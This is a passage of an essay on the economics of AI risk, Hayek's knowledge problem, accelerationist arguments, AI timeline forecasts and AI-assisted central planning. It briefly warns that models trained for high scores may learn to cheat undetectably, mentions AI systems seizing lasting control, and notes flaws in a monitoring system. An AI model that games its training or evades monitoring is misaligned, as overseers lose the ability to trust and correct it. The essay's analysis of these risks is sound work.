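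Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up". Doubling the risk can change the answer from forty years to zero, and nobody can estimate the risk nearly that precisely, so the model is no guide to when to stop. It is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two people could agree about the danger and the growth and still reach opposite conclusions because one cares less about becoming very rich. By the same reasoning, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, since they gain more from extra consumption.

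In a second version, the risk comes only once, when people first adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk of extinction they should accept in return for different benefits.

| What the AI brings | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

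If *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives make far more difference, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When Jones gave more weight to the future, with a *γ* of 2, the acceptable risk fell to 3.1 per cent for unlimited wealth alone but rose to 91 per cent with longer lives included.

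An accelerationist could quote that last figure, but it compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Jones points out in his conclusion that people could also wait until the AI was safer. He adds that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds to the model the option of pausing for safety work. Its writer later corrected an error in the code and found that some pause was best in some cases. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's income per person. In most of the cases he considered, this justified spending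 at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, even without counting future generations.

### What waiting can cost

Delaying AI could also do irreversible harm, because people could die whom it would have saved. This is the serious point behind Andreessen's claim that slowing AI kills. In Jones's example, AI halves the death rate, which saves one person in 200 each year. With eight billion people, a year's delay would mean 40 million more deaths. But if safety work during that year reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than half a percentage point.

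Nobody knows whether a year of safety work would achieve that much, or whether AI would halve the death rate. It is also unclear whether people would have to give up the medical benefits while they waited. A government could hold back the most capable general models and still let researchers use narrower ones to design drugs. Delay would do much more harm if researchers needed the most capable models to find the treatments.

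Waiting could also do permanent political damage. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares new technologies to balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation. Bostrom argues that protection against some black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Toner replies that there are probably many grey balls, whose danger depends on how a society handles them, and that treating them all as black would be a mistake. She also notes a growing concern within AI safety about "stable totalitarianism", a tyranny that AI would help make permanent.

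A small chance of lasting tyranny can outweigh the benefits of waiting. In the example of the $200 billion loss, waiting gained $7 billion. If enforcing the wait had a 3.5 per cent chance of leading to a tyranny that caused an equal loss, the gain would disappear. This is a strong argument against a pause that needed a worldwide police force, but it hardly applies to a company spending another year on tests. Toner adds that AI itself could let a few people seize power permanently, or take power from people altogether, so avoiding government control doesn't remove the danger of permanent control.

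Even an ordinary regulation may be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock observe that a government may lock in badly designed rules if it acts too early, and may no longer be able to do much if it acts too late. The reasoning about option value therefore also applies to laws, and favours those a legislature can easily repeal.

### Learning by release

Many engineers would say that people can only learn to make a technology safe by using it. A chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that when officials restrict a technology because they are uncertain about it, the restrictions can prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, and that uncertainty then justifies keeping the restrictions.

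Fisher and Hanemann considered this problem in 1985 and agreed that the case for starting an irreversible project is stronger if people can learn about it only by starting. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But to find out what an oil spill would do to the coast, the company needs biologists, who can do their work before anyone drills. Fisher and Hanemann thought such research could settle most uncertainty about environmental damage. They also asked how much development people need in order to learn, since one well may reveal nearly as much as twenty.

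AI developers can learn a lot from a limited release. If a chatbot gives a small share of its users harmful medical advice, a trial with 1 per cent of users will reveal the problem and do about 1 per cent of the damage of a full release. A limited release reveals much less about a danger that depends on one rare user. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and that only one of its future users has the skill and the desire to do it. A trial with 1 per cent of users would probably miss that person. If nothing went wrong in the trial, the chance that the model was dangerous would fall only from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Experts could learn much more by trying to get such help from the model before release.

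The engineer's own proposal partly addresses this with an observatory that would collect data on how people use AI, including incidents and near misses, and pass it directly to authorities that could restrict a particular use. The authorities could then act on tests and near misses before anyone suffered harm. This is a sensible plan for dangers that give some warning, though it would need officials with considerable powers. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, likewise finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But the best approach in his model depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits.

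### Errors that a society can survive

Most AI failures are survivable. Customers soon notice some of them, such as bad tax advice, but others are hard to see. If a hiring program turns away good applicants over fifty, the pattern may go unnoticed for years, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. People can learn from this kind of error only if somebody collects figures across many cases.

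Whether people can stop a harm often depends on how a company releases its model. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that anyone can download. Open release lets many more people find and repair faults, which counts in its favour on Hayek's argument, but it also rules out the quick withdrawal that made immediate release the better choice in the example.

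A society may still be able to learn from a larger disaster. If an AI-assisted cyberattack closed a country's hospitals for a week, people would die, and the survivors would probably protect their hospitals better. Governments would also learn a great deal from an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people. Hardly anyone would consider that a trial worth running, so an error is not acceptable just because a society can survive it.

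Nobody would be left to learn from extinction. People under a permanent tyranny might learn plenty, but they couldn't act on it, and the same is true if AI systems took control and kept it. For these few dangers, a film gangster's warning that "your first mistake will be your last" would be right, although Wildavsky made fun of people who refuse all risk by comparing them to that gangster.

Wildavsky also complained that if experience is unsafe, only theory is left. That is a little too gloomy for AI, because researchers can study weaker models for early signs of behaviour that would be dangerous in stronger ones. They would still have to assume that stronger models fail in similar ways.

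## Does the pretence of knowledge count against accelerationists too?

Any argument about AI systems that nobody has built yet has to rest on theory, and Hayek thought people were often much too sure of their theories. In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Hayek (1974) told his fellow economists that their profession had "made a mess of things". Thierer quotes the lecture against people who want governments to ensure alignment. But accelerationists make confident predictions too, and so do some people who fear AI.

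### What economists pretended to know

Hayek argued against the belief that governments could secure full employment by managing demand. Most economists then held this belief because they thought employment rises with total spending. Hayek admitted that theirs was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong statistical evidence, but he thought it was false and blamed it for the inflation of the time.

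Hayek thought people mostly lose their jobs because their work no longer matches what customers want, and because wages and prices don't adjust to correct the mismatch. If customers want fewer ships and more radios, shipbuilders lose their jobs while radio factories can't find staff, even if total spending stays the same. To measure the mismatch, an economist would have to know which wages in each trade would bring supply and demand together, and nobody has those figures. Total spending and total employment do appear in official statistics, so economists studied those and ignored the mismatch. Hayek concluded that there may be better "scientific" evidence for a false theory than for a true one.

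A government that spends more can put shipbuilders back to work on ships that nobody would otherwise have ordered, but those jobs last only as long as the extra money keeps coming. Hayek predicted that heavy unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating, though he didn't say when or how much. In the early 1980s central banks brought inflation down, and American unemployment rose above 10 per cent. Other economists had expected this for other reasons, so it doesn't prove Hayek's explanation, but he was right about the general course of events.

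Hayek called a forecast of this kind a "pattern prediction", because it covers the general features of what will happen but not the details. He had developed the idea in a 1964 essay, *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, using evolution as his main example. A biologist cannot predict which species will be alive in a million years, but can be sure that no horse will give birth to a foal with wings. The Nobel lecture uses the example of a ball game. A spectator who knows the rules can tell what kinds of move to expect, but to predict the result would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles throughout the game. Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are still scientific, because events can prove them wrong.

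More statistics do not always help, because averages cannot replace knowledge of how the parts of a system are connected. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule, because the pressure would be the same if the molecules changed places. But if a hospital's surgeons, cleaners and accountants changed places, patients would die, even though the hospital would still employ the same number of each. Hayek said that societies have "organized complexity", a term he borrowed from the scientist Warren Weaver, which means that it matters how their parts are connected.

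Large AI models are like the hospital in this respect. Developers can predict quite accurately how much better a bigger model will be at guessing the next word of a text, but they have often been surprised by what else it can do.

### A spiral that never ends

Accelerationists make some good pattern predictions. Andreessen writes that markets lift people out of poverty, and there is plenty of evidence that they usually do. But he also believes that technology and markets form a machine that "spirals continuously upward" and will never stop. His evidence is that it has spiraled upward for hundreds of years. That is a good reason to expect more growth under similar conditions, but it can't show that growth will continue forever or under all conditions. Hayek attached conditions even to his claims about competition. He said it produces certain results only among a fairly large number of people,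 whereas only a few companies develop frontier AI.

Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" is even more sweeping, because "any" includes a six-week delay to stop a model from helping people make pathogens. Such a delay might prevent more deaths than it causes. Governments record deaths from car crashes and pandemics, which Andreessen expects AI to prevent, but nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes. The deaths from delay can therefore easily seem more real than the deaths a delay might prevent, a way of thinking Hayek warned economists against.

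Andreessen similarly relies on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But Nordhaus worked from productivity statistics, which leave out most harm to outsiders. An invention that earned its maker $2 million and gave customers $98 million would have the same ratio even if it also did $500 million of damage to people who never bought it.

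*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases its predictions on physics. It claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and predicts that higher intelligence will win out as a result. Physicists developed thermodynamics for systems such as gases, where averages are enough. Hayek called it "scientistic" to mechanically apply a method from one science to a field it was not made for.

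The same writers say that society is too chaotic for officials to control accurately. The two views are consistent, since someone who can't forecast next month's weather can still know that winter will be colder than summer. But this justifies only very general predictions, and some of theirs are quite specific. For example, they say nobody needs to worry about highly intelligent machines that lack consciousness, because conscious ones will have an evolutionary advantage, but that doesn't follow from the theory of evolution.

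Even if the writers are right about where the universe is heading, people may not benefit. They say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, so a world with intelligent machines and no people would fulfil their prediction.

Andreessen does deny being a utopian. He writes that change happens only at the margin, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is "open, not predetermined". Hayek would have agreed, but an open future seems incompatible with a spiral that is certain never to end.

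### Propulsion and plenty

Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Hayek complained in his lecture about people who wanted to replace spontaneous processes with "conscious human control". Anyone who deliberately speeds up AI is trying to influence its pace, so they are steering it as much as someone who slows it down.

Whether Hayek's argument counts against accelerationists depends on who directs and funds the building. Investors who build data centres with their own money are part of the market process that Hayek defended. But Andreessen says President Nixon was right to call in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. He wants to raise the whole world to the American level of energy use and then multiply that by a thousand. A government that tried to meet these targets would be planning production without knowing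 what people would do with the electricity. Andreessen could reply that he only wants regulators to stop blocking reactors. Customers would then decide how many reactors companies built, and no target would be needed.

Hayek ended his lecture by advising people to treat society as a gardener treats plants, by providing good conditions for growth, rather than as a craftsman shapes an object. The Ideas Letter's *Garden, Swarm, Factory* argues that technology founders have since come to see society as a factory instead of a garden, and have adopted "the very engineering mind Hayek set out to critique". The essay connects this change with the founders' recent acceptance of concentrated executive power. The criticism fits companies that seek the state's backing better than it fits the e/acc notes, which object to nearly all control from the top.

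Andreessen also promises abundance. He expects cheap intelligence and energy to make all physical goods as cheap as pencils. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that anyone who talked about "potential plenty" was either dishonest or ignorant, but he was attacking socialists, who had claimed for a century that there could be plenty for everyone if society changed its economic system. The remark isn't aimed at Andreessen, because he expects abundance to come from markets, which Hayek also thought were the best way to make people richer.

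But Hayek's reason for the insult still applies. He thought people welcomed talk of plenty because they didn't want to choose between the things they wanted. Andreessen agrees with Milton Friedman that human wants are infinite, and if that is true, people will always have to choose. Even if pencils and cars cost almost nothing, people will compete for houses with sea views. Andreessen would like as many prices as possible to fall to "effectively zero", but a price of zero gives people no reason to use less of something that has become scarce.

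### The religion of the engineers

The political scientist Henry Farrell accuses techno-optimists of reviving a movement that Hayek ridiculed. Farrell recounts in *The Singularity is Nigh!* that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. A 21-member "Council of Newton" would direct scientific progress. Hayek called this the "religion of the engineers" and gleefully described how it split into feuding sects.

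Hayek quoted a claim from an early journal of the movement that humanity's destiny was "to exploit and modify external nature to its greatest advantage". Farrell compares this with Andreessen's line "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", and finds it odd that Andreessen names Hayek as one of the patron saints of techno-optimism.

Farrell grants that the old religion glorified the state, whereas the new one glorifies markets. In *No Exit Opportunities* (American Affairs, 2024), he calls it the same religion "with the valences reversed". The difference matters more than this suggests, because Hayek objected above all to a few experts directing everyone else, and Andreessen does not propose a council. The musician Grimes comes closer to Saint-Simon. Farrell reports that she called for a "Council of Elrond", with the heads of AI companies and others who understand AI, to set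 AI policy.

Farrell is more convincing about how Andreessen deals with disagreement. Andreessen offers to explain to his opponents that "their fears are unwarranted and the future is bright". He would have to know a lot about the future to be sure of that. Farrell also points out that technological progress depends on political conditions, including a state that is both powerful and constrained. He draws on the philosopher Ernest Gellner, who thought such conditions were very unlikely and arose partly by chance. If Gellner was right, nobody can assume that progress will preserve the conditions that made it possible.

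*Progress is good*, a blog post whose writer admits to not having read the manifesto, replies that faith in progress is two or three centuries old and has mostly proved justified. This is a fair defence of the general belief, but the post also predicts that very advanced AI will probably do less harm than earlier technologies because it will be smarter and more knowledgeable. Past progress provides little support for that prediction, since intelligence also makes harm easier.

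### Predictions of doom

Hayek criticised a forecast of disaster in his Nobel lecture. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to argue that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a century, probably in a collapse. Hayek complained that the media had given the report enormous publicity and ignored devastating criticism from experts. Andreessen also counts "the limits of growth" among his enemies.

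By Hayek's standard, people who are certain that AI will kill everyone are pretending to know too much. They would have to know how companies will train systems that nobody has designed yet, what those systems will try to do, and how people will respond. Farrell regards those who fear AI and those who worship progress as rival sects, and thinks their quarrel has pushed practical questions aside. But likening a belief to a religion doesn't show that it is false, whichever side holds it. One reader objected that Farrell's jokes about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction are no answer to Yudkowsky's arguments.

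A warning requires less knowledge than a prediction. Hayek warned that unemployment would return, without giving a date. An AI researcher can also warn that models trained to get high scores may learn to cheat, and that cheating will be harder to detect as they become more capable. Evidence could count against this warning, for example if more capable models turned out to be steadily easier to check. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent admits uncertainty, but the number can make a guess look like a measurement.

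Forecasts with dates are easier to test. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

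By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier and said they felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

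Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this meant AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, such a large effect had less than a 4 per cent chance of occurring by November. They now all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

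Within a year, the group found that its scenario had been too fast and its model too slow. Hayek's warning about measurable quantities also applies to its methods. The model originally relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In August the group admitted it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would amount to an automated coder. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then believed, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

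The new forecast isn't certain either. The group's different methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and its main evidence was the METR report, which had a wide range. Still, these forecasters made predictions that events could refute, published the results, and admitted that they did not yet know why their model had failed. Nobody can check Andreessen's spiral in this way. There is also much stronger evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research than there is for any particular date. A government would be pretending to know too much if it based its policy on a particular month in 2027, or if it assumed that nothing important could happen before 2030.

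### Who has to prove what?

If both sides know much less than they think, accelerationists can reply that this is a bigger problem for people who want to use force. Hayek saw little objection to overconfidence in the physical sciences, where people who attempt the impossible may still discover something. In society, he wrote, the mistaken belief that using some power would do good is likely to give an authority "a new power to coerce other men". If Andreessen is wrong about the future of AI, his investors may lose their money, but everyone has to obey a regulator even when the regulator is wrong.

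The case for freedom also doesn't depend on Andreessen's predictions. A government can let people worship as they like without knowing which religion is true, and can let them build AI without knowing whether it will make goods as cheap as pencils. So refuting the manifesto isn't enough to justify regulation. The AI Futures Project could revise its forecast within five days of METR's report, but a legislature would have needed far longer to change a law based on the August forecast.

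This is the accelerationists' best reply, and it works well for companies that risk only their own money. It does not help accelerationists who want the government to pay for reactors or data centres, since taxpayers can't refuse to contribute. It is also much weaker when a company's mistake would harm strangers, who bear a risk that no price reflects.

Suppose ten companies have each built a similar model, and releasing it would do more harm than good. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of realising this, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them releases the model. The most optimistic company in effect decides for everyone. A firm that overestimates the value of a tonne of tin loses its own money, but the harm from releasing the model falls on other people.

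A single official who was right 90 per cent of the time would let the harmful model through only 10 per cent of the time, but would also block 10 per cent of good models. Ten independent companies would almost never all block the same good model. The official's advantage in stopping harmful models shrinks if the companies all rely on the same evidence, because they will then tend to be right or wrong together. It makes sense to leave the decision to the companies if a bad release would do little harm, but if it could cause an epidemic, the 65 per cent chance of a bad release matters far more than the occasional loss of a good model.

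Defenders of the reply can object that a developer who endangers strangers doesn't coerce them, because Hayek defined coercion in *The Constitution of Liberty* as forcing someone to serve another person's ends. But Hayek didn't think governments should prevent only coercion. He thought authorities should regulate factory smoke, even though a factory owner whose smoke drifts over the neighbours' houses doesn't force them to serve his ends either.

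Accelerationists can also point out that even drivers and cooks put other people at some risk. As Wildavsky argued about new machines, hardly anything would be allowed if people had to prove it safe first. Andreessen has a point that the Precautionary Principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, at least if it required that kind of proof. But the opposite rule, that governments may not act until they have proof of harm, leaves strangers to bear the risk while nobody knows how large it is.

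Regulators also risk the lives of people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies waiting for an AI-designed drug. Neither side can therefore escape the burden of proof just because the other is ignorant. It makes more sense to require more evidence for decisions that coerce or endanger more people. A government that wants to ban all large models should need much more evidence than one that only wants companies to test them. A company whose model might help someone start an epidemic should likewise need much more than one that sells a recipe app.

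## Would powerful AI solve the knowledge problem?

An AI that could do almost any mental work better than people might also have enough knowledge to run an economy. This is awkward for accelerationists, because they expect AI to become vastly capable, yet one of their main arguments against steering it is that nobody can know enough to do so. If a government could use AI to learn what every factory can make and what every customer wants, a regulator could presumably also use it to learn which models are dangerous.

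### Planning by computer

Socialists have hoped for help from computers before. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network for the whole Soviet economy in 1962, which alarmed the CIA enough that it set up a task force. The network would have cost more than a trillion in today's dollars, and the Soviet authorities refused to pay. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought an electronic computer could solve its equations in less than half a second.

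Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the *Financial Times*, revived the idea in August 2026. INDEP, a network that promotes democratic planning, reprints his opening paragraphs in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu writes that if AI fulfils even part of its promise, it could be "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy". In a passage quoted by Streetwise Professor, he suggests that AI could predict who wants or can produce what, and at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise". In the tin market, such an AI would predict, without any bidding, that the cannery could switch to glass jars for $35,000.

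### Who should run the cafés?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes a narrower and more careful argument about who should own and control what within a business. One of its examples is a café chain with a headquarters and a local manager at each café. The simplest version has two cafés. The managers and headquarters can all put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds.

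Each person's share is what their arrival adds to the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join. A manager could earn something before headquarters joins only if she owns her café. Ownership therefore affects people's shares, and so how hard they work.

The result depends on two numbers. The first, *λ*, measures how much more a manager's effort achieves when headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by planning their menus and deliveries. If there is nothing to coordinate, *λ* is 1. The second, *α*, is the share of her effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters.

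In a third of the possible orders the manager arrives last, and ownership makes no difference to what she adds. In a sixth of them she finds only headquarters there, and her effort is worth *λ* times as much if headquarters owns both cafés. In the remaining half she arrives before headquarters, so she earns something only if the café is hers. Central ownership gives her more reason to work if *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2, or

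*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to work when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to raise the productivity of her effort by more than 60 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. They assume that a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, and that this knowledge cannot be separated from its manager. If headquarters owns both cafés but reaches a deal with only one manager, the other café stands idle and there is nothing to coordinate. Owning the cafés no longer gives headquarters any extra reason to work, but a manager still works harder if she owns her café. Local ownership is therefore better, however large *λ* is.

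AI changes this by separating the knowledge from the manager. A model can learn from sales records and customer conversations what sells on a wet Tuesday, and the company can copy that model at almost no cost. Headquarters can then own the knowledge as well as the ovens, and the original condition applies again.

Headquarters also has to be able to use all this knowledge. If it can keep track of only *K* cafés out of *N*, and the cafés are all alike, central ownership is better when

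*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs a *λ* above about 12, which is hardly plausible. If AI lets it follow all 100, a *λ* of just over 1.2 is enough.

The model shows what would have to change for central control to become worthwhile, but not how much there is to gain from coordination. It also treats local knowledge as something a company can acquire and keep. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralisation may give people less reason to develop their own skills. If managers stopped learning about their neighbourhoods, headquarters would soon be running the cafés on outdated knowledge, unless its AI could detect new tastes by itself.

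Some retailers centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

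These examples fit the model, though large chains have other advantages, such as the power to demand low prices from suppliers. The examples also involve planning within a market. Walmart learns whether it has stocked the right things from whether customers buy them or shop elsewhere.

### Does more computing power help?

Computers have largely answered the objection that planning requires too much calculation, and both sides can accept this. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a computer-science paper that favours planning, treats the calculation as solved but calls the objection that a planner would not know what to compute "still very valid".

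A recent simulation shows how easily a researcher can lose sight of that objection. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computerised planner with simulated markets in 15 invented economies, each with 150 industries. The planner did better every time, averaging between 0.10 and 0.11 on a scale of losses that included unmet needs, pollution and corruption, compared with about 0.31 for an ordinary market.

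But Fernández Salguero points out that the program favoured the planner. It gave the planner data on how much each industry needed from every other, which the market's firms did not use. In a typical economy, 41 per cent of the industries had no firms. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation does not show that planning is better. Like Pareto's equations, the simulation starts by giving the planner most of the knowledge that a real planner would have to find.

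### Knowledge that AI could collect

AI could help a planner much more with knowledge that people already have but cannot easily communicate. Hayek's shipper knew which steamers would sail half empty, and a company can now track every ship and container. AI can even acquire some tacit knowledge. Polanyi was right that schooling in the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill, but some cars now drive themselves because their makers trained them on examples.

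Cosmos Institute accepts this but thinks understanding people is different. In its example, a bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan and senses that something is wrong. She could not list the clues, and her judgement depends on knowing the town and having her own reputation at stake. This describes her thinking well, but a planner's AI could think differently as long as it predicted who will repay as accurately as she does. Lenders already use statistical scores to decide many loans.

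The essay argues more convincingly that somebody has to decide what data to record. If the bank keeps the accounts but not the pauses in the conversation, no model can learn from the pauses. More cameras and microphones would help, but the planner would then need to watch people very closely.

People also have reasons to hide what they know. In reply to Sandbu, Craig Pirrong, the economist who writes the Streetwise Professor blog, pointed out that even private firms struggle to find out what their own employees know, and use accounts and bonus schemes to draw it out. A national planner would have this problem with every firm at once. For example, a factory manager who could make 1,000 parts a week might report 800 to get an easier target. An AI might catch the lie by checking the factory's electricity use, but then the manager would have a reason to run the machines even when they weren't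 making parts.

Pirrong compares modern electricity markets with Lange's scheme. American grid operators collect offers from power stations and bids from buyers, then use a computer to work out which stations should run, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes. This is central calculation on a large scale, but the operators don't have to guess what power costs, because companies make offers with their own money at stake. A planner that did the same for every good would be running many markets.

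### Knowledge that nobody has yet

It is much less clear how AI could replace the knowledge that competition creates. People often don't know what they want until they see it. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* gives the example of going into a shop and coming out with something quite different from what you intended to buy. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research suggested that nobody would want a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, overruled his colleagues. Cosmos Institute argues that the product partly created the demand for it.

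The Walkman succeeded despite the market research, but plenty of other products that research advised against must have failed. A planner could also test a new product by putting it in ten shops and watching what happened. But it would have to pay for trials of ideas it thought hopeless, whereas Hayek's outsider can try such an idea in a market without anyone's approval.

Pirrong also identifies a circularity in Sandbu's plan. Sandbu wants AI to learn about preferences and costs from the prices in vast numbers of transactions. If AI allocated everything, those transactions would stop and there would be no new prices to learn from. Old prices would stay useful for a while, but less so each year.

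*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts AI will soon be able to predict a coin flip, and thinks it even less likely to predict systems whose parts influence one another. He relies on Hayek's 1964 essay on complex phenomena. His argument counts against a planner who needs accurate forecasts, but markets cannot forecast such systems either. Hayek thought markets were better than planners because they adjusted faster, but an AI planner might adjust very fast.

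AI researchers have begun to use markets to organise AI. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step, so an agent can profit by leaving the work in a state that others will bid to continue. The program removes agents that run out of money and makes slightly altered copies of the rich ones. All the agents run on the same language model and differ mainly in their instructions.

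On questions about company finances, the group's score rose from 45 to 60 per cent, while a single agent with all the tools scored 45. On mathematics problems, the group's best run scored 57 per cent and its average run 44, while a single agent scored 52. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies in which one agent beat a group, so the evidence that AI needs markets is mixed. Where bidding helped, the agents discovered useful ways of working through it even though they all had the same underlying knowledge, which supports Hayek's claim about discovery. But the researchers could score the results, and there is no agreed way to score a whole economy.

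The economy will also change as AI improves, so a planner with powerful AI would have to anticipate firms and customers who have it too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that machines may "multiply the number of contingencies" that a planner has to consider. By their formula, if AI lets headquarters follow 100 cafés instead of ten, but also helps people open 1,000 cafés where there used to be 100, central ownership still requires a *λ* of about 12.

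None of this proves that an AI could never plan an economy. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek showed conclusively that central planning is impossible in principle. But so far Sandbu has mainly shown that an AI planner could do better than the Soviet Union, and he would need to show that it could do better than a market where people use AI.

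A safety regulator needs to know less than a central planner does. AI is good at sorting through the kinds of information a regulator needs, such as test results, accident reports and records of how people use a model. It is worst at predicting what people will want from products that don't exist, and a regulator seldom has to know that. Better AI should therefore weaken the knowledge problem more as an argument against safety rules than as an argument against central planning. However, the regulator would probably have to get its AI from the companies it regulates.

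### Islands of planning

As Munger pointed out, companies already plan from the centre. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase quoted a description of firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation". When a manager wants someone to move from packing to sales, the manager gives an order instead of offering a higher price. Coase argued that this saves the cost of finding a supplier and negotiating a contract for every task. But firms get harder to manage as they grow, so a firm stops growing when doing one more task itself would cost as much as paying an outsider. Bylund (2014) traces this theory to the socialist calculation debate and thinks one could read it as a defence of planning.

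AI workers could make the islands much larger. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* emphasises that companies can copy and merge AI workers, which is impossible with people. A company that had trained one excellent AI tax adviser could have 10,000 the same day, all with the same tacit knowledge. Managers could also read everything their AI workers wrote. This would reduce the problem of employees who keep things to themselves, though the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system showed that some of the problem would remain. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

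AI could also make firms smaller. The business school IMD points out that an AI agent can find a supplier, draft the contract and check the delivery. If AI lowers the cost of buying by more than it lowers the cost of managing, Coase's theory predicts that firms will buy more of what they now do themselves.

### Does Hayek's argument apply to the labs?

A follower of Hayek need not object to a frontier AI company merely because it plans, since it plans only its own part of the economy. It pays market prices for chips, electricity and staff, so it can calculate what its plans cost. If it spends billions on a model that people dislike, they can use a rival's, and some can run their own. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a large model that anyone can download and retrain.

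This is a good reply as long as customers have real alternatives. If AI speeds up AI research, those alternatives may not last. If a company is six months ahead of its rival and uses its AI to work twice as fast, after a year its lead will have grown to 18 months of the rival's work. The rival might still catch up by copying the leader's methods, and many customers will accept an older model if it is cheap. But a company that nobody could catch would no longer have to worry much about its mistakes.

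The knowledge problem might hold such a company back. If it tried to run restaurants, hospitals and farms from one office, it would make the mistakes Hayek expected of planners, and smaller firms that knew their customers better could beat it. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), Thinking Machines similarly argues that a handful of companies train most AI and then freeze it, so the AI learns little from the people who use it. Thinking Machines sells tools for adapting models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

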